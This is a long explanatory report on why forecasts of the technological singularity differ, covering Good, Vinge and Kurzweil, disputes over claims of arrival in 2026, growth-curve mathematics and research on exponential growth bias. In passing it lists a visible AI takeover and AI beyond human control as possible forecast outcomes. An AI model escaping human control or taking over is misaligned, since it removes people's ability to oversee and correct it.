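# Why the singularity looks near to some readers and far to others: straight-line and exponential intuitions about technological change

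## What does it mean to call the singularity near or far?

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence makes technological change so fast or so strange that today's expectations no longer hold. People who follow the same news about computers disagree by decades over when it will come. Some doubt it will come at all, and in 2026 the heads of two AI companies announced that it had already come. Some of this disagreement is about the world, but people can also seem to disagree when they are answering different questions, because they use "singularity" for different events and "near" to refer to a date, a probability or a feeling.

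### What the word has meant

Stanislaw Ulam recalled that his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, remarked in the 1950s that accelerating technology seemed to be carrying history towards "some essential singularity". Vernor Vinge repeats the story in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and adds that von Neumann was apparently still thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman machines.

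The idea of the machine comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. His argument works only if the designers improve at least as fast as the design problem gets harder, and people still disagree about whether they would. Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, reduced the debate of November 2026 to this question and thought we could only wait to find out the answer.

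Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present use at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whether in a computer, in a network that "wakes up", in people closely joined to computers or in biologically improved people. He called it a singularity because prediction fails past that point, where "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed first, because they extrapolate for a living, and had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, and the date implied by "within thirty years" gets later each time someone repeats the promise.

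In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and as the culmination of the merger of biological thought with technology. He based his date on computing capacity. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected that by the mid-2040s the capacity people produce each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He rejected the early 2030s because he thought the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough.

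Kurzweil's date for the singularity has changed less than his description of it. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he spoke of multiplying the intelligence of the whole human and machine civilization a billionfold by 2045. The publisher's text for his sequel also gives 2045, but describes a millionfold gain for people from connecting their brains to AI. In Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he described 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI".

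The sequel's timetable also has AI passing human levels by the end of the 2020s and becoming superintelligent during the 2030s. Someone who accepted all of Kurzweil's forecasts but used Vinge's definition would put the singularity around 2030, about fifteen years before Kurzweil does.

### The dispute over whether it has arrived

In 2025 and 2026, the word came into looser use. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", borrowing the name for the boundary of a black hole. He did not define the singularity, and most of what he described was gradual, with wonders becoming routine and the singularity happening "bit by bit". In July 2026 he went further, saying on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has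 arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI had reached the point of improving itself, though none of his remarks in the article contains that definition. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had spoken more cautiously in May of the foothills of the singularity, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed the talk as speculation, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, responded the same month in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that, as far as he knew, none of these executives had defined the term and only he had asked. He then tried several definitions himself. If the singularity means technology beyond human control, he argued, it has not arrived, because people can still switch the systems off. He thought it obvious that Kurzweil's merger had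 not happened. His argument about Vinge's horizon is thin, because he says that people can still see ahead and relies on an entrepreneur's post for support. For Good's definition, he returned to ten tasks from a bet about AI that matches the best humans, and counted at most two that current systems could do.

That count dates from July. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Two days later Elon Musk, who had already declared the singularity in January, wrote "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*. He named no model and offered no criterion. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that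 there was still no car able to drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds pick up in 20 hours, and no robot close to an 8-year-old, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, objected that if machines had reached general human ability, the work would not have needed a mathematician to guide it.

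Musk was judging by the hardest thing a machine had helped to do, while LeCun was judging by easy things that machines still could not do. Good's definition supports neither of them very well. It requires a machine to surpass people at all intellectual activities, so one proof, however great, is not enough. But it covers only intellectual activities, and it isn't clear that driving or housework counts. Marcus complained in July that nobody had said what would count as arrival, and his complaint applies to both Musk and LeCun in November.

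### Four kinds of growth

A forecast needs a threshold, which is the level of ability or effect that counts as arrival, and a curve that leads there. Four curves are common. In the formulas below, x is the quantity, t is the time in years and a is the starting value.

Linear growth, x = a + bt, adds the same amount b every year. If someone puts 100 dollars in a drawer every year, their savings grow linearly.

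Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each period. It can be written as x = a · 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time. Exponential growth can be slow. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account at 1% interest, which doubles in about 70 years. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23. Felten finds the rate of growth in computers remarkable. Capacity doubled every 18 months, a rule of thumb called Moore's law, for roughly fifty years, which multiplied it about ten billion times.

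In hyperbolic growth, x = c/(T − t), where c is a constant, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. As t approaches the date T, the denominator goes to zero and x goes to infinity. Only this kind of curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense, since an exponential stays finite at every date. Kurzweil agrees, and the growth rates he expects are finite but so extreme that they would look like a rupture.

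Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity, and thought that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment under the post. He pointed out that human population once grew by 0.001% a year, later by 0.01%, then by 0.1% and then by 1%, so its doubling time shrank. He accepted that such acceleration has to end somewhere, but wanted to know whether there is still room for growth of 10% or 100% a year. Most people, he said, would call that a singularity even if growth never became infinite.

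Logistic growth, the S-curve, starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling K: x = K/(1 + (K/a − 1) · 2^(−t/d)). Bacteria in a dish, for example, double steadily until food runs short.

Good's argument does not determine which of these curves progress follows. Suppose ability, x, improves at a rate proportional to x^p, where p measures how strongly better machines speed up the making of better machines. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is greater than 1, ability reaches infinity at a finite date, and p = 2 gives the hyperbolic formula above. If p is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Smith's race between harder ideas and better idea-finders is in effect a question about the size of p.

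### From a trend to a date

Setting the formula equal to the threshold and solving for t gives the date. In every row of this table, the quantity starts at 1, has to reach 1,000, and is 2, or very nearly 2, after the first year.

| Growth | Formula | Years until 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, adding 1 a year | 1 + t | 999 |
| Exponential, doubling every year | 2^t | about 10 |
| Hyperbolic, infinite at year 2 | 2/(2 − t) | just under 2 |
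| Logistic, ceiling at 2,000 | 2,000/(1 + 1,999 · 2^(−t)) | about 11 |
| Logistic, ceiling at 900 | 900/(1 + 899 · 2^(−t)) | never |

Someone who had watched only the first year could defend any of these answers. Kurzweil holds that most forecasters go wrong here by projecting today's pace forward in a straight line. Whether the record of technology fits an exponential or the early part of an S-curve is a separate question.

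For exponential growth, the time to reach a threshold X is t = d · log2(X/a), where a is the starting value and d is the doubling time. Because of the logarithm, the date is not very sensitive to the threshold. If the threshold rises from 1,000 to 10,000, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year needs about 13 years instead of about 10, while one that starts at 1 and grows by 1 a year needs 9,999 years instead of 999. The date is more sensitive to the doubling time, since doubling it from one year to two also doubles the wait.

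Vinge reports that participants at an August 1992 workshop disagreed about how far computers fell short of the human brain in raw power. One minority thought the largest machines were within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold gap closes in about 15 years, around 2007, and a ten-billionfold gap in about 50, around 2042. A ten-million-fold difference between the estimates therefore moves the date by about 35 years.

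Vinge drew a different conclusion from the larger gap. He thought that if it was real, hardware might level off in the early 2000s, before matching the brain's power, and the singularity might never come. He was assuming an S-curve with a low ceiling rather than the continued doubling used in the calculation above. He also didn't think that matching the brain's power would be enough, since writing the software would probably take many false starts.

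### Date, probability and feeling

In its plainest sense, "near" means an early date, but a forecast date can be a median or a mode. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the singularity is as likely as not to have happened. The mode is the single most likely date, and it can be years earlier than the median if the forecaster also allows for long delays.

"Near" can also mean a high probability within some period, as in Good's statement about the twentieth century. Two people may both have 2040 as their median, but one who spreads her guesses over the whole century will give a much higher chance to the next three years than one who is fairly sure of the years around 2040. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would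 arrive before 2028. One of its forecasters had moved his median for a lesser threshold, an AI that can take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz put the chance of that AI arriving in 2027 somewhat below even, but still thought that any plan which needs more time than that is a bad plan. A chance of that size is enough for someone making plans to treat the event as near.

He also lists what people may be forecasting: a given capability, an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, the end of human involvement in AI research, a visible takeover by AI, or everyone's death. A probability is of very little use unless the forecaster specifies which of these it refers to.

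The last sense is psychological distance, or how far away an event feels, as distinct from the date a person gives it. Vinge expected to wait decades but still felt the event was too close, admitting that he might be more comfortable regarding these events from "one thousand years remove ... instead of twenty". Altman believed in 2025 that the takeoff had already started, yet he found life fairly ordinary and the takeoff "much less weird than it seems like it should be". The rest of this report considers what changes the date, what changes the probability, and what changes only the feeling.

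## What is the argument that people expect too little because they think in straight lines?

Kurzweil explains the disagreement by arguing that most people misjudge the pace of technological progress and so expect large changes too late. He made this argument in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and again in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He claims that technological progress speeds up exponentially, and that people assume it will continue at the rate they have recently experienced, which he calls the intuitive linear view. If both claims are true, someone who correctly judges how much work an invention still needs will still expect it too late, and the error grows with the amount of work.

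Kurzweil gives two reasons why well-informed people would think in straight lines. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, and recent experience dominates memory, so even people who have lived through an acceleration feel that change goes at today's pace. Kurzweil thinks scientists are also so close to the difficulties of their current problem that they forget how much better their tools will be in ten years. He warns of the opposite mistake too, citing investors in the internet bubble of the late 1990s, who had noticed an exponential trend but expected far more of it than it could deliver.

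Kurzweil's favourite example comes from a debate about nanotechnology. A Nobel laureate on the panel said that nobody would see self-replicating nanoscale machines for a hundred years. Kurzweil replied that this was about right at the current rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every decade, so the work would take only 25 years.

### Why progress would accelerate

The first premise rests on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. People use the tools from one stage of technology to build the next, so better tools lead to still better ones sooner. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and now design them on computers. In a short statement of the law for Edge's *2004 : WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004), he adds that innovators try to improve things by multiples, so their gains multiply instead of adding up. A technology that becomes cheaper and more useful also attracts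 more money, which pays for further improvements.

The 2001 essay includes a small model of this. Let V be computing power per dollar, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. So dW/dt = kW, which is exponential growth, or the case p = 1 in the rule for self-improvement given earlier. He then lets spending on computers, N, grow exponentially too. The equation becomes dW/dt = kNW, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially. He saw this "double" exponential in the prices and speeds of 49 historical machines, where computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by about 2000.

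The weak point is the assumption about W, which means that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know. If later discoveries are harder to make, p falls below 1 and growth is slower than exponential.

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he thinks engineers move to another method when one nears its limit. He counts the integrated circuit as the fifth "paradigm" of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

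S-curves can add up to an exponential, but they don't have to. Suppose a new method starts a new curve every eight years, and each curve levels off ten times higher than the last. The total then climbs in steps, growing tenfold every eight years, or doubling about every 2.4 years on average. If each new curve adds the same amount instead, the total climbs in a straight line. Exponential growth therefore requires each ceiling to be a multiple of the last and new methods to keep arriving on schedule.

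### What the history of chips shows

In 2002 the researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that chips had never followed Moore's law at all. He objected partly that the law kept changing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, wrote that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he wrote about the most complex chips and expected a doubling every two years. The famous 18-month doubling time came from a colleague and referred to processing power.

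Tuomi found from Intel's own figures that the number of transistors on a processor doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the 1980s, and only every 54 months across the early Pentium families. If the count had doubled every 18 months from 1971, the chips of 2000 would have had some 1.4 billion more transistors than they did. He also showed that a chart-maker can easily straighten a trend by choosing how to date each chip. For example, one memory chip could be placed in 1976, when it became available, or perhaps in 1983, based on its sales.

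This is good evidence against a steady doubling, but weaker evidence against exponential growth. Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. That is about 14 doublings in 29 years, or one every two years, although a late surge in memory built into the processors accounts for some of the increase. Kurzweil defended the exponential in a reply to Tuomi in 2003. He had never relied on transistor counts, and in the 2001 essay he chose computing speed per dollar as the better measure because it also captures improvements in design. Tuomi doubts that measure too, because there is no simple way to compare the processing power of machines that do different kinds of work.

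A later study partly supports both men. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) used data from Intel and its forerunner Fairchild to track the number of transistors per square millimetre on the densest chip each year from 1959 to 2013. Density rose in six S-shaped waves, typically tenfold or more in about six years, and each wave was followed by at least three nearly flat years. The waves fitted the data better than an exponential whose rate changed once. By their figures, each wave levelled off roughly eight to twenty times higher than the one before, and the midpoints were six to eleven years apart. So for half a century the limits kept multiplying and new methods arrived fairly regularly. But this doesn't guarantee a seventh wave, and Burg and Ausubel found that miniaturisation had slowed since 2000.

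### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil's best-known figures are about progress as a whole rather than chips. He says that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000, and that the first hundred years' worth will take only 25 years.

Getting these figures requires doubling the rate of progress every ten years and counting each decade at the rate it reaches at its end. The first decade then counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460 over the century. The first two decades give 60 years of progress. The third runs at eight times the original rate, so the 40 more years of progress needed to reach 100 take five calendar years, for a total of 25. Kurzweil does seem to have calculated this way. *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk he gave,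 gives 10,000 years of progress in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100, and the same method produces 10,220 and 20,460.

But a rate that doubles every decade reaches its final value gradually, not at the start of the decade. If it rises smoothly with doubling time d, progress over T years is (d/ln 2) · (2^(T/d) − 1), where ln 2 is about 0.693.

| How the rate of progress changes | Years of progress in a century | Calendar years for the first 100 |
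|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 10 years, counted at each decade's closing rate | 20,460 | 25 |
| Doubles every 10 years, smoothly | about 14,800 | 30 |
| Doubles every 10 years, counted at each decade's opening rate | 10,230 | 34 |
| Doubles every 20 years, smoothly | about 900 | 43 |
| Doubles every 40 years, smoothly | about 270 | 58 |
| Stays the same | 100 | 100 |

The first three rows differ only in how they add up the progress. Kurzweil used the method that gives the largest total, but even the smallest is a hundred times what a straight line would give for the century. The doubling time matters far more. If it is 20 years instead of 10, the century's total falls by a factor of about sixteen, while the panellist's nanomachines move only from 30 years away to 43. The 20,000 years is therefore the least reliable figure, while the claim that a hundred years' work would take a few decades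 holds even with quite large errors in the assumptions.

### What a year of progress measures

The argument assumes that progress comes in units that can be added up. Kurzweil says the "paradigm-shift rate", the rate at which people change their basic technical approaches, doubles every decade, but there is no agreed way to count these changes.

Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the unit used to measure it. Suppose computing power doubles every year. Someone who counts calculations per second sees each year bring more progress than all the earlier years together. If they counted doublings instead, they would see one every year, and a century would bring exactly a hundred years of progress at today's rate. Counting doublings is reasonable, because each tenfold increase in speed may well matter about as much to users as the one before.

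People do measure economic output. The economist Arnold Kling, writing on Econlib (2005), thought that if innovation doubled every decade, productivity growth should too. If productivity grew 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005, it would grow 7% a year in the next decade and 14% in the one after, rising about sevenfold by 2025. American productivity growth instead stayed in the low single figures. Some of his readers had expected this. Barkley Rosser pointed out that patents had been accelerating for decades with little effect on productivity, perhaps because research brings diminishing returns. Bernard Yomtov said that his computer was many times more powerful than the one he had five years earlier, but that it had not made him many times more productive.

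Kurzweil could reply that productivity is the wrong measure. He may be right, but then he needs to name another measure that covers technology as a whole, and his attempt at one is a chart of history.

### The countdown chart

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes how Kurzweil turned a reflection on computer hardware into a law about the direction of the whole universe. His chart *Countdown to Singularity* shows how he did this. It plots each milestone in the history of life and technology by how long ago it happened and how long it took until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. Two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line.

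Such a line is easy to produce. If a historian lists one event from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, one from 1,000 and one from 100, the gaps are 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years. Each gap is nine-tenths of the age of the earlier event, so on Kurzweil's axes they make a perfect line. Most people describe the recent past in finer detail than the distant past, and that habit is enough to produce the pattern. *2006* (2007), a paper on the history and future of AI, presents a list of historical turning points in which each interval is half the one before, so that history seems to converge around 2040. But it also suggests that important events may always seem to speed up towards the person looking back, and that this may be why there have always been prophets of the end.

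Kurzweil anticipated this objection and combined fifteen lists of key events, from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and got the same line. This rules out one compiler's quirks as the explanation, but not a habit that all the compilers share, and they were all looking back from about the same date. The physicist Theodore Modis, who condensed the lists into the 28 milestones that Kurzweil also plots, concedes in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that such lists may carry the personal biases of whoever draws them up. His error bars cover only the scatter in the dates.

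Another problem with the line is that, if each gap is a fixed share of an event's age, the gaps shrink to nothing at the present, whenever the chart is drawn. The writer Kevin Kelly objected on his site, The Technium, that any chart of this kind puts the singularity "just about now". A reply in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), apparently by Kurzweil, says that the chart only shows past acceleration and that nobody should extend the line. It recommends an ordinary time axis for the future, which he had already used to chart the years people took to adopt the telephone, television and mobile phone. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil adds that he meant a horizon that is hard to see past, never a point of infinity.

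This is a fair answer to Kelly, but it means that the chart gives no date. The chart also doesn't support the ten-year doubling, because on a line like this the pace doubles whenever the time left until the present halves, which is hyperbolic growth. The figure of 20,000 years therefore depends on the adoption times of a few communication technologies and on the record of computing.

Modis himself drew the opposite conclusion from the same milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and treated all milestones as equally important, so a milestone counts as adding more complexity when the next one follows sooner. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, found that an exponential and an S-curve fitted the record about equally well, except that the exponential was too high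 at the latest point. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the S-curve predicted one in 2033 and another in 2078. Modis saw none on the scale of the internet or nuclear energy, and counted that as evidence against the singularity.

A year later he decided that the arrival of AI in 2023 was a milestone after all, comparable to the internet, and a new fit put the next milestone between 2050 and 2052. By his own count, the exponential was wrong four times out of five and the S-curve was ten years late. That count depends on his choice of milestones, and someone who would include the smartphone or gene editing would score the two curves differently.

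### Do people really draw straight lines?

Kurzweil supports his second premise mostly with stories, and a forecast of a late date doesn't show how the forecaster arrived at it. The panellist may have meant a hundred years of work at today's pace, as Kurzweil assumed, or he may have allowed for faster progress but thought the machines extremely hard to build.

The Human Genome Project is a better case because it has numbers. In the 2001 version of the story, critics made a straight-line forecast that the work would take thousands of years at the speed of the time. In the 2005 version, Kurzweil says that biochemists had sequenced one ten-thousandth of the genome in a year and expected the rest to take a century or more, even with reasonable advances. A straight-line forecast would have been 10,000 years, so to expect a century they must have assumed that the speed would double about every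 eleven years. They were thinking exponentially, but with much too long a doubling time. If the speed had doubled every year, the job would have taken about thirteen years, and the project did finish within its planned fifteen.

People can also expect too much. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil predicted it would take five to ten years because researchers had already done it in mice, but no such drug appeared in that time. Stories like these can't show how common straight-line thinking is, but psychologists have tested it more directly in the laboratory.

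In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the law of accelerating returns and his two main dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, gives those dates as 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human can and 2045 for the singularity. It objects that he treats an exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable. The main change is the smaller gain in intelligence promised in the publisher's text.

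But by 2024, Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, was so close that assuming acceleration made little difference to it. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, the five years to 2029 contain about six years of progress at the 2024 rate. Someone who agreed with Kurzweil about everything except the acceleration would therefore have expected human-level AI in 2030 instead of 2029, and the singularity in 2071 instead of 2045. Anyone who in 2024 put human-level AI in the 2060s must have disagreed with him about something else, such as how much work was left or what would count as human level.

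## How badly do people misjudge exponential growth, and can they be corrected?

Kurzweil inferred from other people's forecasts that they were extrapolating in straight lines. Psychologists have tested this idea by showing people the start of a growing series and asking them to predict a later value.

This research began with an experiment that Willem Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria published in 1975. They showed people a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. The figures are the first five powers of e, rounded, so each is about 2.7 times the one before. If the index kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 22,026. Ninety per cent of the subjects guessed less than half of that. Later researchers named this tendency to underestimate exponential growth bias. They usually ask people not to calculate, because they want to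 measure intuition.

### A fifth of the exponent

Wagenaar and Sagaria found a formula that described the answers well. When a quantity grows as e^(bt), it multiplies by e^b every year, but people continue it as if it multiplied by only α · e^(βb). β is the share of the exponent they take into account, and α is a general willingness to name large numbers. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar restate the result as a β of about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and about 0.04 for most who saw a graph.

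For the pollution index, b is 1. If α is also 1 and β is 0.2, a person predicts that the index will reach about 403 in five years, a value it would actually reach in one. If β is 0.04, she predicts about 181.

Both answers are lower than a straight line would give. The index rose by 93 in its last year, and adding 93 five more times gives 613.

But the experiment is flawed, because nobody told the subjects that the growth was exponential. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argued that without a stated rule, no way of continuing a series is the correct one. For example, a fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through all five numbers and reaches 4,353 in the target year. A subject who gave that answer would have fitted the data perfectly but still been among the 90% counted as wrong.

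The experiment shows that people don't continue such a series exponentially when they aren't told the rule. That matters for Kurzweil's argument, because nobody tells people the growth rule of a technology either. But the experiment can't show that people misjudge growth they know to be exponential, since testing that would require telling them the rule.

### When people know the growth rate

In a 1983 experiment that Jones describes, Gideon Keren told people that an object had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 over the last four years, and that inflation had been 70% a year and would stay there. He then asked for the price 13 years later. The right answer is 3 × 1.7^13, or about $2,971. The median answer was $20.70, which is close to a straight-line projection, since adding the last year's rise of $1.24 to $3.00 thirteen times gives about $19.

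Keren's first subjects were Canadians, who had known only low inflation. He later asked Israelis, who had recently lived through high inflation. The Israelis also guessed too low, but by less. Experience of fast growth therefore seems to improve people's guesses, at least about the kind of growth they have experienced.

Other experimenters who told participants the growth rate found the same bias. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, a study of how people judge the spread of a disease, 65% of those asked to judge growth of 9% a day underestimated it, as did 90% of those asked to judge growth of 26% a day.

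For the University of Utah dissertation *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) asked 455 Americans what one dollar would be worth after 20 and 40 years at a given interest rate. At 10% a year, 61% of people guessed too low for 20 years and 79% for 40 years. At 50% a year, all 82 people given that rate guessed too low for 40 years. Their median answer works out to about $135, while the correct answer is about $11 million.

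These large errors look smaller when converted into time. The last column of the table shows how long the growth would have taken to reach the median answer. For the disease, the true values imply an outbreak that started with about 970 cases and grew for 30 days.

| Question | True answer | Median answer | Time really needed to reach the median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keren's price, 70% a year for 13 years | $2,971 | $20.70 | 3.6 years |
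| Meikle's dollar, 50% a year for 40 years | $11,057,332 | about $135 | 12 years |
| Disease, 26% a day for 30 days | 999,253 | 15,000 | 12 days |
| Disease, 9% a day for 30 days | 12,923 | 5,000 | 19 days |

In these cases people judged as if growth took 1.6 to 3.6 times as long to reach a given level as it really does. If they made the same mistake about dates, they would expect an event due in ten years to take 16 to 36 years. The error in time is much smaller than the error in amounts, but it is enough to produce a disagreement of decades.

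People may not make the same mistake about dates. Timmers and Wagenaar showed students falling series and asked when each would reach a certain level. The right answer was always 1980, five years after the last figure. Even the students at the third quartile, who were among the less accurate, were at most two years late. But people generally judge falling series better than rising ones, and a forecast of the singularity concerns a rising one.

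Payment and access to tools don't remove the bias. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2012), the economists Levy and Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to financial questions. Participants answered online and could use calculators or ask friends, yet 96% underestimated compound growth to some degree. Neither age nor education made a difference.

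The size of the bias depends on how researchers measure it. Some experiments infer what people believe about growth from their choices between sums of money. In these experiments, a person who values a second thousand dollars less than the first will seem to undervalue growth even if she predicts it perfectly. Königsheim, Lukas and Nöth (2017), in *Individual Preferences and the Exponential Growth Bias*, allowed for this and found a bias about half as large, which is still substantial. Experiments that ask people for a number avoid the problem. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, reviewed the research and found the bias in many settings and populations, with both experimental and observational methods.

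### Are the guesses straight lines?

Exponential growth bias includes more than Kurzweil's intuitive linear view, because a person may expect growth to speed up and still greatly underestimate it. The biochemists in Kurzweil's story about the genome seem to be an example, as they appear to have assumed a doubling about every eleven years.

The 1975 formula describes people of this kind, because α · e^(βb) is still a constant growth factor, but one that is too small. In 2009 the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman used the formula to measure the bias of American households from one question in surveys of 1977 and 1983. According to Levy and Tasoff, Stango and Zinman found that people with more bias had more short-term debt relative to their income, held a smaller share of their assets in stocks and had lower net worth.

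Levy and Tasoff thought the formula had several defects. It makes people wrong even after one year, when no interest has yet compounded. It also has no place for someone who takes compound interest for simple interest, and about a third of their sample did exactly that. They proposed instead that a person mentally divides the interest into two parts. One part, a share s, earns further interest, and the rest lies idle, as if under a mattress. If P is the starting sum, i is the yearly rate and T is the number of years, she expects

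P · [(1 + s·i)^T + (1 − s)·i·T].

With s = 1 this is exponential growth, and with s = 0 it is a straight line. The median value of s in the sample was 0.53.

The two formulas lead to very different expectations, as the table shows for a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year. The figures are based on an α of 1 and on the assumption that a value of s measured with questions about money would hold at this much faster growth rate.

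| What the person expects | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years | Years until 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True doubling | 2 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | about 10 |
| Levy and Tasoff's median person, s = 0.53 | 2 | 75 | about 4,950 | about 16 |
| 1975 formula, β = 0.2 | 1.15 | 4 | 16 | about 50 |
| Straight line, s = 0 | 2 | 11 | 21 | 999 |

The differences between the rows matter as much as their distance from the truth, because a bias that everyone shared would make all their forecasts late by the same amount and cause no disagreement. In Levy and Tasoff's sample, about a third of people were at s = 0, while half were at 0.53 or above. If such people relied only on intuition, they could read the same trend and disagree about a date by centuries.

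Shrinking quantities can be used to test the formulas against each other, because a straight line overestimates their decline, whereas it underestimates growth. A series that falls from 22,026 to 403 in four years, losing nearly two-thirds each year, should stand at 3 five years later, but a straight line through its last two points drops below zero within a year. When Timmers and Wagenaar showed students such series, the typical student expected too little decline. The best quarter answered correctly, and the median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, about three times as high as for rising series. They concluded that the students were not extrapolating in a straight line.

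Levy and Tasoff found the reverse. An asset that loses 10% a year is worth 59% of its original value after five years, but someone who subtracts 10% five times expects 50%. People in their experiments tended to err towards the lower figure. The contradiction may come from how the questions were asked. People given a percentage are tempted to multiply it by the number of years, while people given a list of values can see that the falls are getting smaller.

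For rising quantities, the share of people who expect straight-line growth also varies with the task. *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) found that most participants in an experiment expected retirement savings to grow linearly over 40 years. In Meikle's experiment, straight-line growth at 50% a year would have given $21 after 40 years. The median answer was $135, more than six times that, so most of these participants did expect growth to speed up, but the median was still too low by a factor of about 80,000.

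People can extend straight-line trends accurately on a graph. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. Participants were precise and showed little bias when the trend was linear. With money, however, people seem to have trouble even with addition. Timmons and McGowan (2024), who study saving for pensions, describe a systematic tendency to underestimate how much savings add up to, even without interest. Some of the error in savings experiments may therefore have nothing to do with compounding.

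Kurzweil's description fits a sizeable group of people, and in some tasks most of them. The rest also underestimate growth, because they allow for too little acceleration. Telling them that growth is exponential would not help much, since they already expect it to speed up.

### Why more data can make things worse

Showing people more figures from an exponential series can make their extrapolations worse. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports an experiment on 128 psychology students in Leiden, who saw the same stretch of growth described with three, five or seven figures. One version read 3, 20, 148, and another read 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148. Students who saw three figures gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven, and so came closer to the exponential value. The number of years the figures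 were said to cover made no significant difference.

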